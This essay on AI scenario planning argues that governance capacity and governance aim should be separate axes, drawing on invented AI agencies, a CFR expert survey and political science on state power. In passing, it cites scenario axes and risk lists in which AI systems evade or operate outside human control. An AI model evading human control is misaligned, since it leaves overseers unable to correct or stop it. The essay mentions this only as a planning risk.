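# Governance Capacity and Governance Aim as Separate Axes in AI Scenarios

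## What is a governance axis in an AI scenario?

In scenario planning, people prepare for an uncertain future by writing several contrasting stories about how the world might turn out and testing their plans against all of them. Stories published together for this purpose form a scenario set. They differ along scenario axes, which are uncertain factors that planners draw as lines between two extreme outcomes, such as cheap energy and expensive energy. In scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI), a governance axis covers the rules on AI and the institutions that uphold them.

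The simplest governance axis runs from weak to strong. It mixes two questions: how much the authorities can make AI developers do, and whether those requirements are relevant to the danger that matters.

Two hypothetical countries each set up an AI agency with 300 staff, the same budget, and the same legal powers to demand documents from a developer, fine it, and hold back the release of a model. Legislators in one country tell their agency to test models for dangerous cyber capability, meaning skill at breaking into computer systems. Legislators in the other tell theirs to check that every chatbot is labelled as a machine. For someone worried about a severe cyberattack, the two agencies have equal capacity but different aims.

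### Preparing for more than one future

Forecasting models mostly extend past trends. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), notes that a modeller can vary an assumption such as economic growth to get high, medium and low results, but the model still assumes that the whole system works in one fixed way. Over a long period the system changes, and the model becomes less reliable. Shell, the oil company, turned to scenarios for this reason. According to *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005), forecasts do reasonably well until the world changes in a major way, and then they fail when the consequences are worst. Shell's planners accepted the uncertainty and included it in their reasoning instead of looking for better forecasters.

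AI is particularly hard to forecast. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar past cases, but Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI strategy, argues that many questions about the largest AI risks have no similar past cases. The evidence it cites from forecasting records is more mixed. One analysis found that forecasters on the platform Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, while an analysis of a different set of AI questions rated them higher.

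The wording of a question also moves the answers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put such machines to work, the median was 2116. Even within a single definition, a change of framing can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of this RAND report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

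Forecasts are still useful. Sarma and colleagues find that some of the inputs, such as trends in computing power, are informative, and recommend that planners use forecasts to work out which futures to prepare for. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) makes this a rule for governments, whose plans cannot simply follow the likeliest forecast and have to "carry the spread". As Convergence Analysis notes, few strategies will work in every scenario, so planners must eventually ask which scenarios are more likely.

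Planners test a policy by supposing that one of the stories has come true, asking how the policy would fare, and then doing the same for the other stories. GO-Science advises them to pursue the options that work in every scenario and revise those that work in none; an option that works only in some can become a contingency plan. For example, a hospital group might spend little on its own cyber defences because it expects the national AI agency to catch dangerous models before release. That plan might work in the country with the testing agency, but it leaves the hospitals exposed in the country where the inspectors check labels.

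The hospital group need not believe that either country will exist. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) describes scenarios as plausible alternatives for challenging assumptions, and says their value for policy depends on transparent construction and a clear relationship to decisions. Constructing a scenario consists mostly of choosing its axes.

### How planners make an axis

Planners first agree on a scoping question, which sets the subject and the time span. The hospital group might ask, "How exposed will our hospitals be to cyberattack in 2040?" Planners then derive an axis in three steps.

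The first is to list the factors that could change the answer. GO-Science suggests working through political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental headings, so that no field is missed, and wording each factor as a change with a direction. "Sustained economic growth in China" is clearer than "the economy". The hospital group's list might include ageing hospital software, cheaper AI models, the national AI agency's powers, and the task legislators give it.

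Next, planners place every factor on a grid by importance and certainty. Factors that are important and fairly certain, such as the aging of the hospital's software, call for action now and need no scenario. Planners put less important factors on a watch list or drop them. GO-Science calls the remaining factors, which are both important and uncertain, critical uncertainties. The manual recommends having at least ten of them before drawing any axes. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, describes the same ranking by importance and uncertainty.

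A factor's place on the grid depends on who is planning. The hospital group cannot decide what the AI agency does, so the agency's task is an uncertainty for the group but a choice for the legislators. Convergence Analysis observes that, for scenario factors in general, what one actor must take as given another may be able to change. For a related reason, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures for British policymakers, leaves out any policy intervention by the UK government. Departments want to test their own policies against the scenarios, which they could not do if the scenarios already contained those policies.

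The last step is to define two extreme outcomes for each remaining factor. GO-Science asks for opposites and warns that they are "not necessarily positive or negative". The extremes don't have to be absolute either. Each axis in *AI Scenarios 2030* runs from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 for adoption still means widespread use of AI, because so many people already use it. Some planners also mark stages between the extremes. *Stress-testing university AI governance* moves from AI that assists a person who stays in control, through AI that carries out a delegated task, to AI with standing authority to act, and looks for the first stage at which a university's written policies fail.

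The labels at the ends of an axis determine what it measures, and planners can easily combine too many variables into one. *Scenarios* (2024), a workshop sheet that accompanies the GO-Science manual, uses a pandemic as its worked example. One axis runs from cross-border collaboration to insularity and nationalism. The other runs from a short pandemic with decisive responses and fast vaccine development to a long one with disorganised responses and slow vaccine development. Because the second axis combines the pandemic's length with the quality of the response, it has no place for a long pandemic that governments handle well.

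Scenario builders sometimes notice this and fix it. In its first set of AI scenarios, GO-Science treated labour displacement as part of the adoption axis. After peer review, it gave displacement its own axis in the 2026 set to avoid conflating how widely people use AI with how AI affects employment. The hospital group could likewise use one axis for the agency's powers, from being unable to obtain a developer's documents to being able to hold back a release, and another for its task, from checking labels to testing for cyber capability. The two invented agencies would then share a point on the powers axis and be at opposite ends of the task axis.

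Some evidence suggests that such choices matter more than a scenario's headline topic. In the library of AI crisis scenarios behind *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, scenarios within one class of threat varied about as much as scenarios from different classes. The paper infers that the axes, more than the class labels, are the critical inputs for planning. That inference depends on one library and the reliability of its ratings, and the paper does not claim that the library or its ratings are representative.

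Planners combine axes to create scenarios. The simplest method is to cross two axes, which gives a two-by-two grid of four scenarios. With more factors, planners can use morphological analysis, which lists the possible combinations and removes the inconsistent ones.

### Capacity, aim and the reference danger

A governance regime is the set of laws, agencies, standards and agreements that constrain AI developers and users in a scenario. In each of the invented countries, it is the agency and its statute. In a scenario about world politics, it might be a treaty and its inspectors.

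Capacity is how far a regime can make, monitor and enforce rules on the actors it covers, whatever the rules are for. A rule adds little capacity if nobody can check compliance. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) similarly argues that effective governance depends on the capacity to observe, interpret, influence and adapt, as well as on having rules. The paper uses "regime" more broadly, to include the finance, infrastructure and productivity of the AI economy. Both invented agencies can observe, since developers must hand over documents, and influence, since they can hold back a release.

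An agency that can adapt its rules in a month has more capacity than one that needs five years, but its speed doesn't determine whether the new rules will address the right danger.

A statement about capacity should specify which actors it covers, because either agency might control every domestic developer but have no control over a foreign company whose model anyone can download. Capacity is also harder to transfer between tasks in practice than in the example. An agency hires people for its task, and label inspectors could not immediately take over cyber testing. The example sets this difficulty aside by giving both agencies the same staff, so that only their tasks differ.

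Aim is how well a regime directs its enforced effort toward a stated danger. It can be on target, off target or counterproductive. If the danger is severe cyberattack, the testing agency is on target. The labelling agency is off target, since a correctly labelled chatbot can help an attacker as much as an unlabelled one. The labelling agency would become counterproductive if it also required developers to publish a list of unrepaired security flaws in their systems.

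The definition refers to enforced effort because an agency's official purpose can differ from what it enforces. If the testing agency's inspectors spent their year on labels, its aim would be off target regardless of its statute. Aim is also separate from results, since a well-aimed agency can miss a dangerous model and a country with a badly aimed one can avoid harm by luck. "Capacity" and "aim" are not standard terms in scenario planning in quite these senses. These working definitions let an analyst make two judgments about a regime instead of the single one that a weak-to-strong scale allows.

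The stated danger, or reference danger, is the harm against which an analyst scores aim. The score depends on which danger is chosen. If the reference danger were fraud by chatbots that pose as people, the labelling agency would be on target and the testing agency off target, but the capacity of both would be unchanged. The analyst must name the danger before scoring, because an analyst who picked it afterwards could make almost any regime look well aimed.

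For a published scenario set, the reference danger is the main danger named in the set. Severe cyberattack is a realistic choice for the example, because GO-Science lists AI-enabled cyberattacks among the risks that could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements in AI. The same list includes scientific capabilities with both peaceful and harmful uses, AI systems that operate outside human control, and human dependence on AI. Anyone who scores a regime in that set has to say which of these risks the score refers to.

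### What published governance axes record

Scenario builders use governance axes to measure different things. Some measure cooperation, such as the global cooperation axis in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which runs from a world where rivalry over powerful and militarised AI drives fragmentation and conflict to one where nations still compete but agree on shared standards for AI governance.

Others include enforcement. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report on a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, ran between April and June 2026, with 362 responses. The questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked respondents to place the world of 2035 on a slider. At one end, all major countries follow common rules with enforcement mechanisms, and at the other, each has its own competing framework.

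An axis can also represent how strict the rules for developers are, or what the people who govern prioritise. The OECD (2024) built four scenarios by varying how much a global governance system prioritises safety and responsibility, and how much it prioritises inclusion and access.

Still other axes describe outcomes. At the low end of the security axis in *AI Scenarios 2030*, AI systems often evade human control, and malicious use is severe and widespread. At the high end, the systems act as intended, and misuse is rarer and less severe.

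## Why does a single weak-to-strong scale mislead?

The labels "weak governance" and "strong governance" could fit almost any of these axes. People call governance strong when its rules are strict, when it has power over companies, or when it succeeds in reducing harm. A country can have one of these without the others, and none of them is the same as aim.

### Strict rules, power and success

How strict a law is on paper is separate from whether anyone enforces it. The European Union's AI Act is strict on paper, since it bans some practices outright and requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks, document it, provide for human oversight and monitor it after sale. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compare the AI policies of seven countries and the EU in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. They point out that the Act's operation depends on coordination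 among the bodies that enforce it, on their resources and on the completion of technical standards.

A policy's level of detail also doesn't show how much power it has. Voluntary guidance can describe a practice more fully than a binding law does, yet carry no penalty for a company that ignores it. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, without penalties for private companies.

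Capacity is the power to enforce rules. One recent American agreement has reasonable content but almost no capacity. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord on advanced AI, whose safeguards include independent evaluators and oversight by company boards. In CFR's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin calls the accord "conspicuously noncommittal". The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, but nothing in the document legally requires them to.

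Martin used to be deputy director of the US committee that screens foreign investment for security risks. By law, any agreement the committee makes with a company to reduce such a risk must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The effectiveness requirement is close to a test of aim, because the terms have to address the risk in question, while the others concern capacity.

Success means less harm. Political scientists who study international agreements have a similar idea of an effective regime. *Regime Consequences* (2004) defines effectiveness as the extent to which a regime achieves its purpose. Capacity and aim both contribute to success, but so do luck, developers' voluntary precautions, and the initial size of the danger.

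A scale of success makes a poor scenario axis, although it has the advantage that a regime with irrelevant rules can score well only by luck. Planners want to find out whether a plan would prevent harm, and on this scale the scenario already contains much of the answer. A low score also doesn't show what to fix. A country may suffer cyberattacks because its inspectors could not get a developer's documents, or because they got the documents and spent the year checking labels. The inspectors need legal powers in the first case and new instructions in the second.

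Prabhakar and colleagues use separate criteria for whether a country's policies govern serious AI risks and whether the responsible institutions can carry those policies out, much as political scientists separate a state's power from its purposes. They give no credit for a large economy or plentiful computing power, because such resources make some commitments feasible but don't determine the quality of regulation. Their scores rate policies on paper and do not estimate enforcement success or outcomes, so a high score does not prove that a country is safe.

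### What the CFR survey measured

Careful researchers can confuse these meanings too. In its survey on the world of 2035, CFR paired its governance slider, which ran from "fully coherent" to "fully fragmented", with a slider for how many actors could build frontier AI (the most advanced AI of its time), which ran from two or three to dozens. Combining the two sliders gave four possible worlds.

| | Fragmented governance | Coherent governance |
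|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated capability** | Contested Hegemony | Regulated Bipolarity |
| **Diffused capability** | Fragmented Multipolarity | Inclusive Governance |

The coherent end of the scale partly measures capacity, because it requires enforced common rules, but its definition leaves out what the rules are for. If every major country enforced a common rule requiring labels on chatbots, a respondent would have to place that world at the coherent end, no matter how exposed its hospitals were to cyberattack.

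The fragmented end has a different problem, which is that its wording doesn't imply the countries' competing frameworks are weak. The United States, China and the EU could each test models rigorously for cyber capability under separate laws, and the world would still count as fragmented. It would have gaps, because each regulator would have little power over developers abroad, but it might still be better protected than the world of common labels.

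CFR left the same gap when it later asked about the chance of a binding AI treaty by 2035. It specified verification beyond voluntary reporting, modeled on nuclear safeguards, but did not name a danger the treaty would have to address.

Of the 362 responses, 237 covered every section. Brandt and Segal report a mean coherence score of 32 and a median of 29, where 100 is full coherence, though respondents saw the scale reversed. More than 80 percent gave a score below 50, and 52 percent gave one below 30. On the other slider, respondents split into two groups, with only 10 percent between 40 and 60, so the expectation of fragmentation is the much clearer result. CFR recruited from its own members and a network of partner institutes, and 84 percent of those who gave a location were in North America, so this expectation reflects the views of a particular group.

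Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, place the expected fragmentation under the heading "Experts Agree That Governance Is Failing". The slider alone cannot support that heading, since a respondent who expects separate national frameworks has not said whether they will protect anyone. Brandt and Segal also report that more than 70 percent see a serious AI accident as a trigger for change, and infer that things will get worse before they get better. In the full results, the change respondents expected was more coherent governance. Treating that as an improvement assumes that the common rules would address the right danger, but legislators acting in a hurry may focus on the accident that just happened.

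The heading has better support from a separate question, in which only 5 percent expected domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep pace with AI. Whether institutions can adapt in time is part of capacity, so this result and the fragmentation result together make a fair case that these experts expect capacity to be inadequate. Brandt and Segal also cite a March 2026 poll, again about amount, in which 74 percent of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

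Yet the respondents did worry about aim. Their top concerns included job losses, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the regulator meant to oversee them. A captured regulator may keep its staff, budget and legal powers and use them to protect established firms, so capture is mostly a failure of aim, which the coherence slider does not represent.

The omission also affects how people compare the four worlds. CFR asked respondents to rank them by stability, which it defined as the likelihood of great-power conflict, crisis and systemic disruption. To rank Regulated Bipolarity, a respondent had to guess what its rules regulate. Someone who pictured limits on autonomous weapons and someone who pictured copyright rules could give opposite rankings even if they agreed about AI and world politics.

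Separate written narratives of the four worlds might settle such points, but CFR does not appear to have published any as of early October 2026. The questionnaire describes each world in only one line, such as "Diffused capability, coherent governance", and the results page presents "plausible alternative futures" in an interactive graphic. Until CFR publishes narratives, an analyst can place the four worlds on a rough scale of capacity but has little basis for scoring their aim.

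### Two regimes with the same score

A simple formula, invented here for illustration, shows what planners lose when they combine capacity and aim:

**protection = capacity × aim**

Capacity runs from 0, where a regime can enforce nothing, to 1, where it can enforce any rule on every actor it covers. Aim runs from −1, where all of the enforced effort makes the reference danger worse, through 0, where the effort has no effect on the danger, to 1, where all of it reduces the danger. Protection can therefore be negative, meaning the country would be safer from this danger with no regime.

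Multiplying capacity by aim fits the definitions better than adding them. An agency protects nobody if it has a perfect mandate but no powers, or unlimited powers but an irrelevant mandate, yet in both cases it would score above zero if the two were added.

Suppose the reference danger is severe cyberattack and three countries have different agencies. A small testing agency has few legal powers but spends most of its effort testing for dangerous cyber capability. A large mixed agency has twice the testing agency's capacity but spends most of its effort on labels. A large disclosure agency makes developers publish lists of unrepaired security flaws, which attackers read.

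| Regime | Capacity | Aim | Protection | After adding 0.3 to capacity | After adding 0.3 to aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small testing agency | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Large mixed agency | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Large disclosure agency | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.18 | −0.27 | 0 |

The testing agency and the mixed agency both provide protection of 0.18, so they score the same on a scale of success. On a scale of power, the mixed agency scores twice as high. A government can't tell from either scale whether to increase an agency's capacity or improve its aim. For the testing agency, adding 0.3 to capacity doubles protection to 0.36, while adding 0.3 to aim raises it only to 0.27. For the mixed agency, these gains are reversed, so giving it more inspectors without changing its task would produce the smaller gain.

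A step in capacity adds the size of the step multiplied by aim, and a step in aim adds the size of the step multiplied by capacity. So as long as aim is positive and the steps cost the same, the government gains more by raising whichever number is lower. If the costs differ, raising the higher number can be better. The mixed agency, for example, gains twice as much from a step in aim as from a step in capacity, so extra capacity is the better purchase only if it costs less than half as much.

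The usual advice to strengthen governance is wrong for the disclosure agency. Raising its capacity from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers protection from −0.18 to −0.27, because more developers have to publish their flaws. On a weak-to-strong scale, this change looks like progress. The government would do better to leave the agency's powers alone and end the publication requirement, which would raise protection to 0.

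### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers one danger at a time. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) draw lessons for AI from older international regimes, including the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer. The treaty encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are potent greenhouse gases, in place of substances that deplete ozone. This substitution was on target if the reference danger is ozone loss, but counterproductive if it is climate change, at least compared with a substitute that does not warm the climate. The treaty's members later agreed on an amendment to deal with HFCs.

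The scale also leaves out side effects. A government that prevented cyberattacks by inspecting every private computer could score close to 1. Research on regime effectiveness has a similar limit. According to *Regime Consequences*, such research considers side effects only where they bear on the regime's purpose, and is one part of a broader study of what regimes cause.

A single number for aim can also describe very different agencies. An aim of 0.3 might mean that the whole staff works on a mildly useful task, or that 30 percent of the effort goes to an excellent task and the rest is wasted. Or the agency's good work might outweigh some harmful work, in which case the easiest improvement is to stop the harmful part.

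The multiplication assumes that half the capacity gives half the protection, which is doubtful for a danger that one careless developer can cause. A regime that covers nine developers out of ten may provide much less than nine-tenths of the protection, especially if the one it misses is the least careful.

Nobody can measure capacity and aim to one decimal place. Prabhakar and colleagues score policies against ordered descriptions, which can rank policies but can't show how far apart they are. With such scores, 0.3 of capacity and 0.3 of aim are not comparable amounts, so the advice to raise the lower number no longer follows. The warning about negative aim doesn't depend on the units, because if a regime's enforced effort makes a danger worse, more of the same effort will usually make it worse still.

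### Do capable regimes also aim well?

The formula also allows capacity and aim to vary independently. The main objection to a separate axis is that in practice they don't, because competent regimes tend to aim well. On this view, skilled testers notice which models are dangerous, and an agency that can demand a developer's documents learns things outsiders don't know. A government able to build such an agency can probably also write it a sensible mandate. A planner who knows a regime's capacity could then guess its aim, and one scale would be enough.

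This is plausible where mistakes show up quickly and the people who set the agency's task want to reduce the danger and can change the task. For example, a road-safety agency that concentrates on the wrong hazard will keep seeing crashes in its figures. One scale is also enough when aim does not vary between the scenarios, as when a ministry is choosing a budget for an agency whose task it has already settled.

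Feedback is much weaker for rare and severe harms. The country may go years without a major cyberattack while the label inspectors work, and nobody will learn from this that the inspections were irrelevant. People might even credit the inspectors for the lack of attacks.

Capacity can also attract people who want to redirect it. Cihon and colleagues warn that the qualities that give a central institution political power may worsen the effects of regulatory capture, and that a single institution may be cheaper to lobby than many. They cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. They don't think fragmentation solves the problem, because powerful actors can afford to send representatives to every forum and smaller ones cannot. They argue that much depends on the institution's design, and that locking in an inadequate one could be "a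 fate worse than fragmentation". On CFR's slider, a world locked into common, enforced and inadequate rules would still rate as fully coherent.

In their account, the World Trade Organization (WTO) is a capable regime that hinders other regimes. They describe its power and record as so formidable that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with its rules. If environmental damage is the main concern, a less capable trade regime might have been safer.

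Aim can also change while the state behind it stays much the same. In January 2025 the US federal government revoked an executive order that had directed agencies to act on AI safety and security, as Prabhakar and colleagues recount, and a new order called for removing barriers to AI development. The government kept its courts, its budget and most of its expertise that month, but it gave up some of its instruments along with the old order, so this was not purely a change of aim. People disagree about which aim was better, and someone who fears losing a technological race more than unsafe models may prefer the new one. On either view, no one could have predicted the change from the general capacity of the American state.

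These cases show that governance capacity and sensible aims can occur separately, but not how often they do. Cihon and colleagues used their cases to illustrate trade-offs, and a different selection might have included many competent regimes with sensible aims.

To find out, researchers would have to name a danger in advance and assemble a large group of regimes without regard to how well they turned out. One team would score capacity and another would score aim, without seeing each other's scores, since a regime's good reputation could otherwise raise both. If the two scores rose together and few regimes combined high capacity with poor aim, the objection would be right for that danger. It would be stronger if regimes that gained capacity later improved their aim, which would suggest that competence corrects aim rather than merely occurring alongside it in rich countries.

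The framework by Prabhakar and colleagues provides some of what such a test needs, because it scores coverage of serious risks and readiness to implement separately. But they applied it to only eight jurisdictions, which they picked for contrast and do not regard as a representative sample. With eight cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The scores also describe official documents, while aim depends on what agencies enforce.

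Even a correlation as strong as 0.8 between capacity and aim would leave 36 percent of the variation in aim unexplained. A forecaster who wants only the most likely aim might accept that, but a hospital group testing its plans against several futures has more reason to care about exceptions to the pattern, because it is likely to rely on the national agency most when the agency is powerful.

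## How have political scientists separated state power from its purposes?

Political scientists compare governments with very different aims, so they have had to distinguish how much a state can do from what it does. Their distinctions don't match capacity and aim exactly, though some come close on capacity.

### Two senses of a powerful state

Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguishes two things people may mean by "the power of the state", despotic power and infrastructural power. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out political decisions throughout its territory.

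Mann, a sociologist, illustrates the difference with the Red Queen, who can have anyone beheaded on a whim. Her despotic power is almost unlimited, but in historical empires, the subjects of such a ruler were fairly safe once out of sight. An elected government today cannot behead its critics, but it can tax their income at source, which Mann says no state could do before about 1850. He combines high and low levels of the two kinds of power to get four types of state.

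| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal | Bureaucratic |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial | Authoritarian |

Medieval European states come close to the feudal type and Rome to the imperial type. Mann classifies capitalist democracies as bureaucratic, and thinks Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tended toward the authoritarian type.

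Infrastructural power is nearly the same as capacity, except that only states have it. Despotic power is very different from aim, because it concerns whose agreement rulers need before they act. A dictator and a parliament could each have an AI agency spend a year on chatbot labels.

Mann comes closest to discussing aim when he explains the word "bureaucratic". He writes that a bureaucracy has a high organisational capacity "yet cannot set its own goals". Groups outside the state set those goals. A planner who wants to predict which rules a democracy will enforce therefore needs to know who controls it.

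His history of writing suggests that the tools of government are just as open to different uses. Scribes in Mesopotamian temple storehouses used early writing to record property and debts, and writing later supported the first empires. Once simpler alphabets reached traders and village priests, writing also strengthened the empires' rivals.

Mann treats despotic and infrastructural power as conceptually independent but expects them to affect each other in practice. A state with more infrastructural power makes more binding rules, which makes despotic power over individuals and minorities more likely. He also suspects that despotism somewhat weakened the infrastructural power of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. Such effects don't justify merging the two axes, because an analyst needs both to describe them.

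### Doing more and doing it well

In *State-Building*, the political scientist Fukuyama (2004) separates the scope of a state's activities from the strength of its institutions. His horizontal axis is scope, and it uses a World Bank list of state functions that runs from minimal ones, such as defence and law and order, to ambitious ones, such as industrial policy. His vertical axis is strength, meaning how well a state enforces its laws and performs the functions it has taken on.

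The distinction had practical consequences. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Washington's standard advice to developing countries was to reduce the scope of the state by privatising and deregulating. Many governments also weakened their institutions in the process, so they stopped doing necessary things or did them worse. Russia gave up central planning and then could not collect income tax. New Zealand also cut back what the state did, but it managed what was left better. On a single scale from big government to small, the two countries moved in the same direction. Fukuyama tells these histories in a few sentences, and Russia had many other troubles in those years, but the contrast still shows how a single scale can hide the most important difference.

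Scope still differs from aim because it measures how many functions a state takes on and how ambitious they are, not what they are for. A country whose agency tests models for cyber capability could fall at the same point on Fukuyama's chart as one whose agency checks labels. Fukuyama does, however, state his standard, economic growth, before judging which corner of the chart is best, and he picks limited scope with high strength.

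A state's strength also varies between functions. Fukuyama observes that many states are effective at jailing journalists but cannot issue visas or register businesses. He attributes some of this variation to how many decisions an agency makes and how easily others can monitor their effects. A central bank makes few decisions, and bad ones soon show up as inflation, so ten economists with doctorates could set up a competent bank almost anywhere. Ten experts could not fix a school system, because it makes hundreds of thousands of decisions whose results are hard to measure.

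On this account, the two invented AI agencies would face different problems. Label inspectors have many chatbots to check, but anyone can see whether a label is there. Cyber testers may have only a few advanced models to test each year, though outsiders will struggle to tell a good test from a poor one. Legislators who change an agency's task may therefore also change how much capacity it needs.

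### Can a measure of governance leave out ends?

Nine years later, Fukuyama's *What Is Governance?* (2013) took purposes out of the definition altogether. It defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not it is democratic. Governance in this sense is execution, or how well officials carry out the wishes of political leaders, so an authoritarian regime can be better governed than a democracy.

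His reason is methodological. Development experts commonly believe that democracy and good governance support each other, but nobody can test this if the definition of governance already includes democracy. The belief that competent AI regimes have sensible aims has the same problem, because an analyst who counts a sensible aim as part of capacity will find the two together whatever the facts are.

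Bo Rothstein, a political scientist who studies corruption and the quality of public institutions, objects that governance is hard to judge without considering its ends. In Fukuyama's account of the objection, it is unclear that a state with ruthlessly efficient concentration camp guards is better governed than one whose guards take bribes. Fukuyama grants the difficulty but doubts that anyone who includes ends in the assessment will know where to stop. People who opposed the invasion of Iraq would hardly call the US military low-quality for carrying it out. He then sets the extreme cases aside because virtually all governments share goals such as education, health and public safety, and for those it is enough to assess how well a government delivers them.

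That last step works less well for AI because governments disagree about what AI rules are for, and the US federal government changed its position in January 2025. An analyst who measures only execution leaves open the question on which governments differ most.

Rothstein himself proposes that officials should be impartial. In *What Is Quality of Government?*, Rothstein and Teorell (2008) say that when officials implement a law or policy, they should consider nothing about a person or case that the law or policy did not specify beforehand. Their opening example is two run-down coffee sheds beside an airport in St. Lucia. The women who run them do not invest in tables and chairs because the authorities could evict them as squatters at any time, and because they doubt they could afford the health inspectors' bribes.

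Although Rothstein insists on norms, he and Teorell decline to judge policies. They see no agreed way to say which policies are sound, and the Nordic countries, with their high public spending, rank near the top in most studies of government quality. They also worry that if experts at international organisations decide what counts as sound policy, voters and parties will have little left to decide.

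The two sides disagree less than the example of the camp guards suggests, because both leave out the content of policy. They differ over whether to include a norm about how officials treat people. Including that norm does not solve the problem of the guards. Fukuyama points out that a guard who killed everyone he was ordered to kill would be more impartial than one who spared prisoners for bribes. Rothstein and Teorell face a similar difficulty with apartheid laws. They hold that a state with such laws cannot have high-quality government, however impartially officials apply them, because the laws conflict with the political equality that should govern access to power. To apply this exception, an analyst has to look at what the laws require, so Rothstein and Teorell do not leave out the content of policy entirely.

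A test of impartiality would identify some regimes with the wrong aim. Rothstein and Teorell count regulatory capture as a failure of government quality, even when no bribe is paid. But if legislators chose the wrong task, the label inspectors could treat every developer alike and score perfectly on impartiality.

In a set of lecture slides, Rothstein argues that words such as "good" and "quality" make a norm-free definition impossible. He is right about those words, but an analyst can measure "capacity", meaning what a regime is able to enforce, without approving of the regime, as long as readers do not take a high score as praise. Judging governance overall does require a view of its ends. Instead of using all-purpose indicators of governance, Andrews (2014) would ask first what governments need to do for their citizens and only then how they could do it. This order suits a planner who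 has already named a reference danger.

Fukuyama does not exclude ends entirely. He acknowledges that leaders can give officials self-undermining tasks, and he adds a second dimension, autonomy, which is the freedom that leaders allow a bureaucracy. Officials with too little autonomy spend their time following detailed rules, and those with too much start to choose their own goals. In Imperial Germany and pre-war Japan, military services of very high quality took over foreign policy-making from the political authorities. If the danger of concern is a ruinous war, these were capable organisations with the wrong aim.

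### How the World Bank defines regulatory quality

The best-known governance scores mix capacity with purposes. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators combine many existing surveys and expert ratings to score countries under six headings, including government effectiveness, regulatory quality and control of corruption. Their creators define governance partly as the capacity to formulate and implement "sound policies". Rothstein and Teorell object that this definition does not separate the content of policies from the procedures of government.

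The Bank's description of regulatory quality goes further, covering the perceived ability of a government to formulate and implement sound policies and regulations that permit and promote private sector development. The ability to formulate and implement is capacity, but "sound" requires a judgement about content, and promoting private business is a specific aim that someone worried about severe cyberattacks may not share. A government that restricted dangerous AI models could lose points for burdening developers and gain points by dropping the restriction.

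Fukuyama reports Rothstein's view that the World Bank's governance indicators contain policy preferences, and gives a preference for more regulation as an example. But if the Bank's wording for regulatory quality implies any preference, it is for less regulation.

China's scores show how hard the results are to interpret. In 2010 it ranked in the 45th percentile for regulatory quality, with a score of −0.23 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Readers cannot tell from this score whether the raters thought China could not enforce its rules or whether they disliked the rules it enforced. On government effectiveness, China was in the 60th percentile and the United States in the 90th. Fukuyama doubted that China's figure meant much, because he thought the central government managed the economy superbly while many local authorities had huge problems.

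Researchers may lose little by leaving policy content out of measures of government quality. Teorell (2009), in *The Impact of Quality of Government as Impartiality*, polled public administration scholars about the impartiality of institutions in 52 countries. With few exceptions, their ratings were about as closely related to social outcomes, such as economic growth and trust in institutions, as the World Bank's indicators were. Experts may rate officials as impartial because their country is prosperous, so the result is suggestive at best. The same concern applies to the World Bank's scores.

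### What AI governance indices count

Several organisations now publish national scores for AI. Albayaydh and Flechais (2026), in *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*, argue that one such score, the AGILE Index, follows the logic of an older tool, the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations (CMM). Assessors score a state's institutions, and readers take the score as a sign of how well its people are protected. The CMM's developers and partners have used it more than 120 times in over 85 countries, mostly through workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups.

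The model has "capacity" in its name, but a country can earn many of its points just by having rules and programmes. It can advance on the legal dimension by passing a data protection law that nobody can enforce, and score well on public awareness by running a campaign, however few people it reached. Jordan has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy. In a Jordanian household described by Albayaydh and Flechais, a domestic worker may not know that the living-room camera streams to a phone she has never seen, and she could not name an authority to complain to.

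The table sorts some indicators from these instruments, along with the two criteria that Prabhakar and colleagues used for national AI policies.

| Indicator | What it mainly records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law (CMM) | Existence of rules | Whether anyone can enforce it |
| National awareness campaign (CMM) | Existence of a programme | How many people it reached |
| Education, training and skills (CMM) | Capacity | What the trained people work on |
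| Readiness to implement AI policy (Prabhakar and colleagues) | Capacity on paper | Whether agencies use their powers |
| Coverage of serious AI risks (Prabhakar and colleagues) | Aim on paper | Where agencies put their effort |
| Regulatory quality (World Bank) | Capacity and aim together | Which of the two explains a score |

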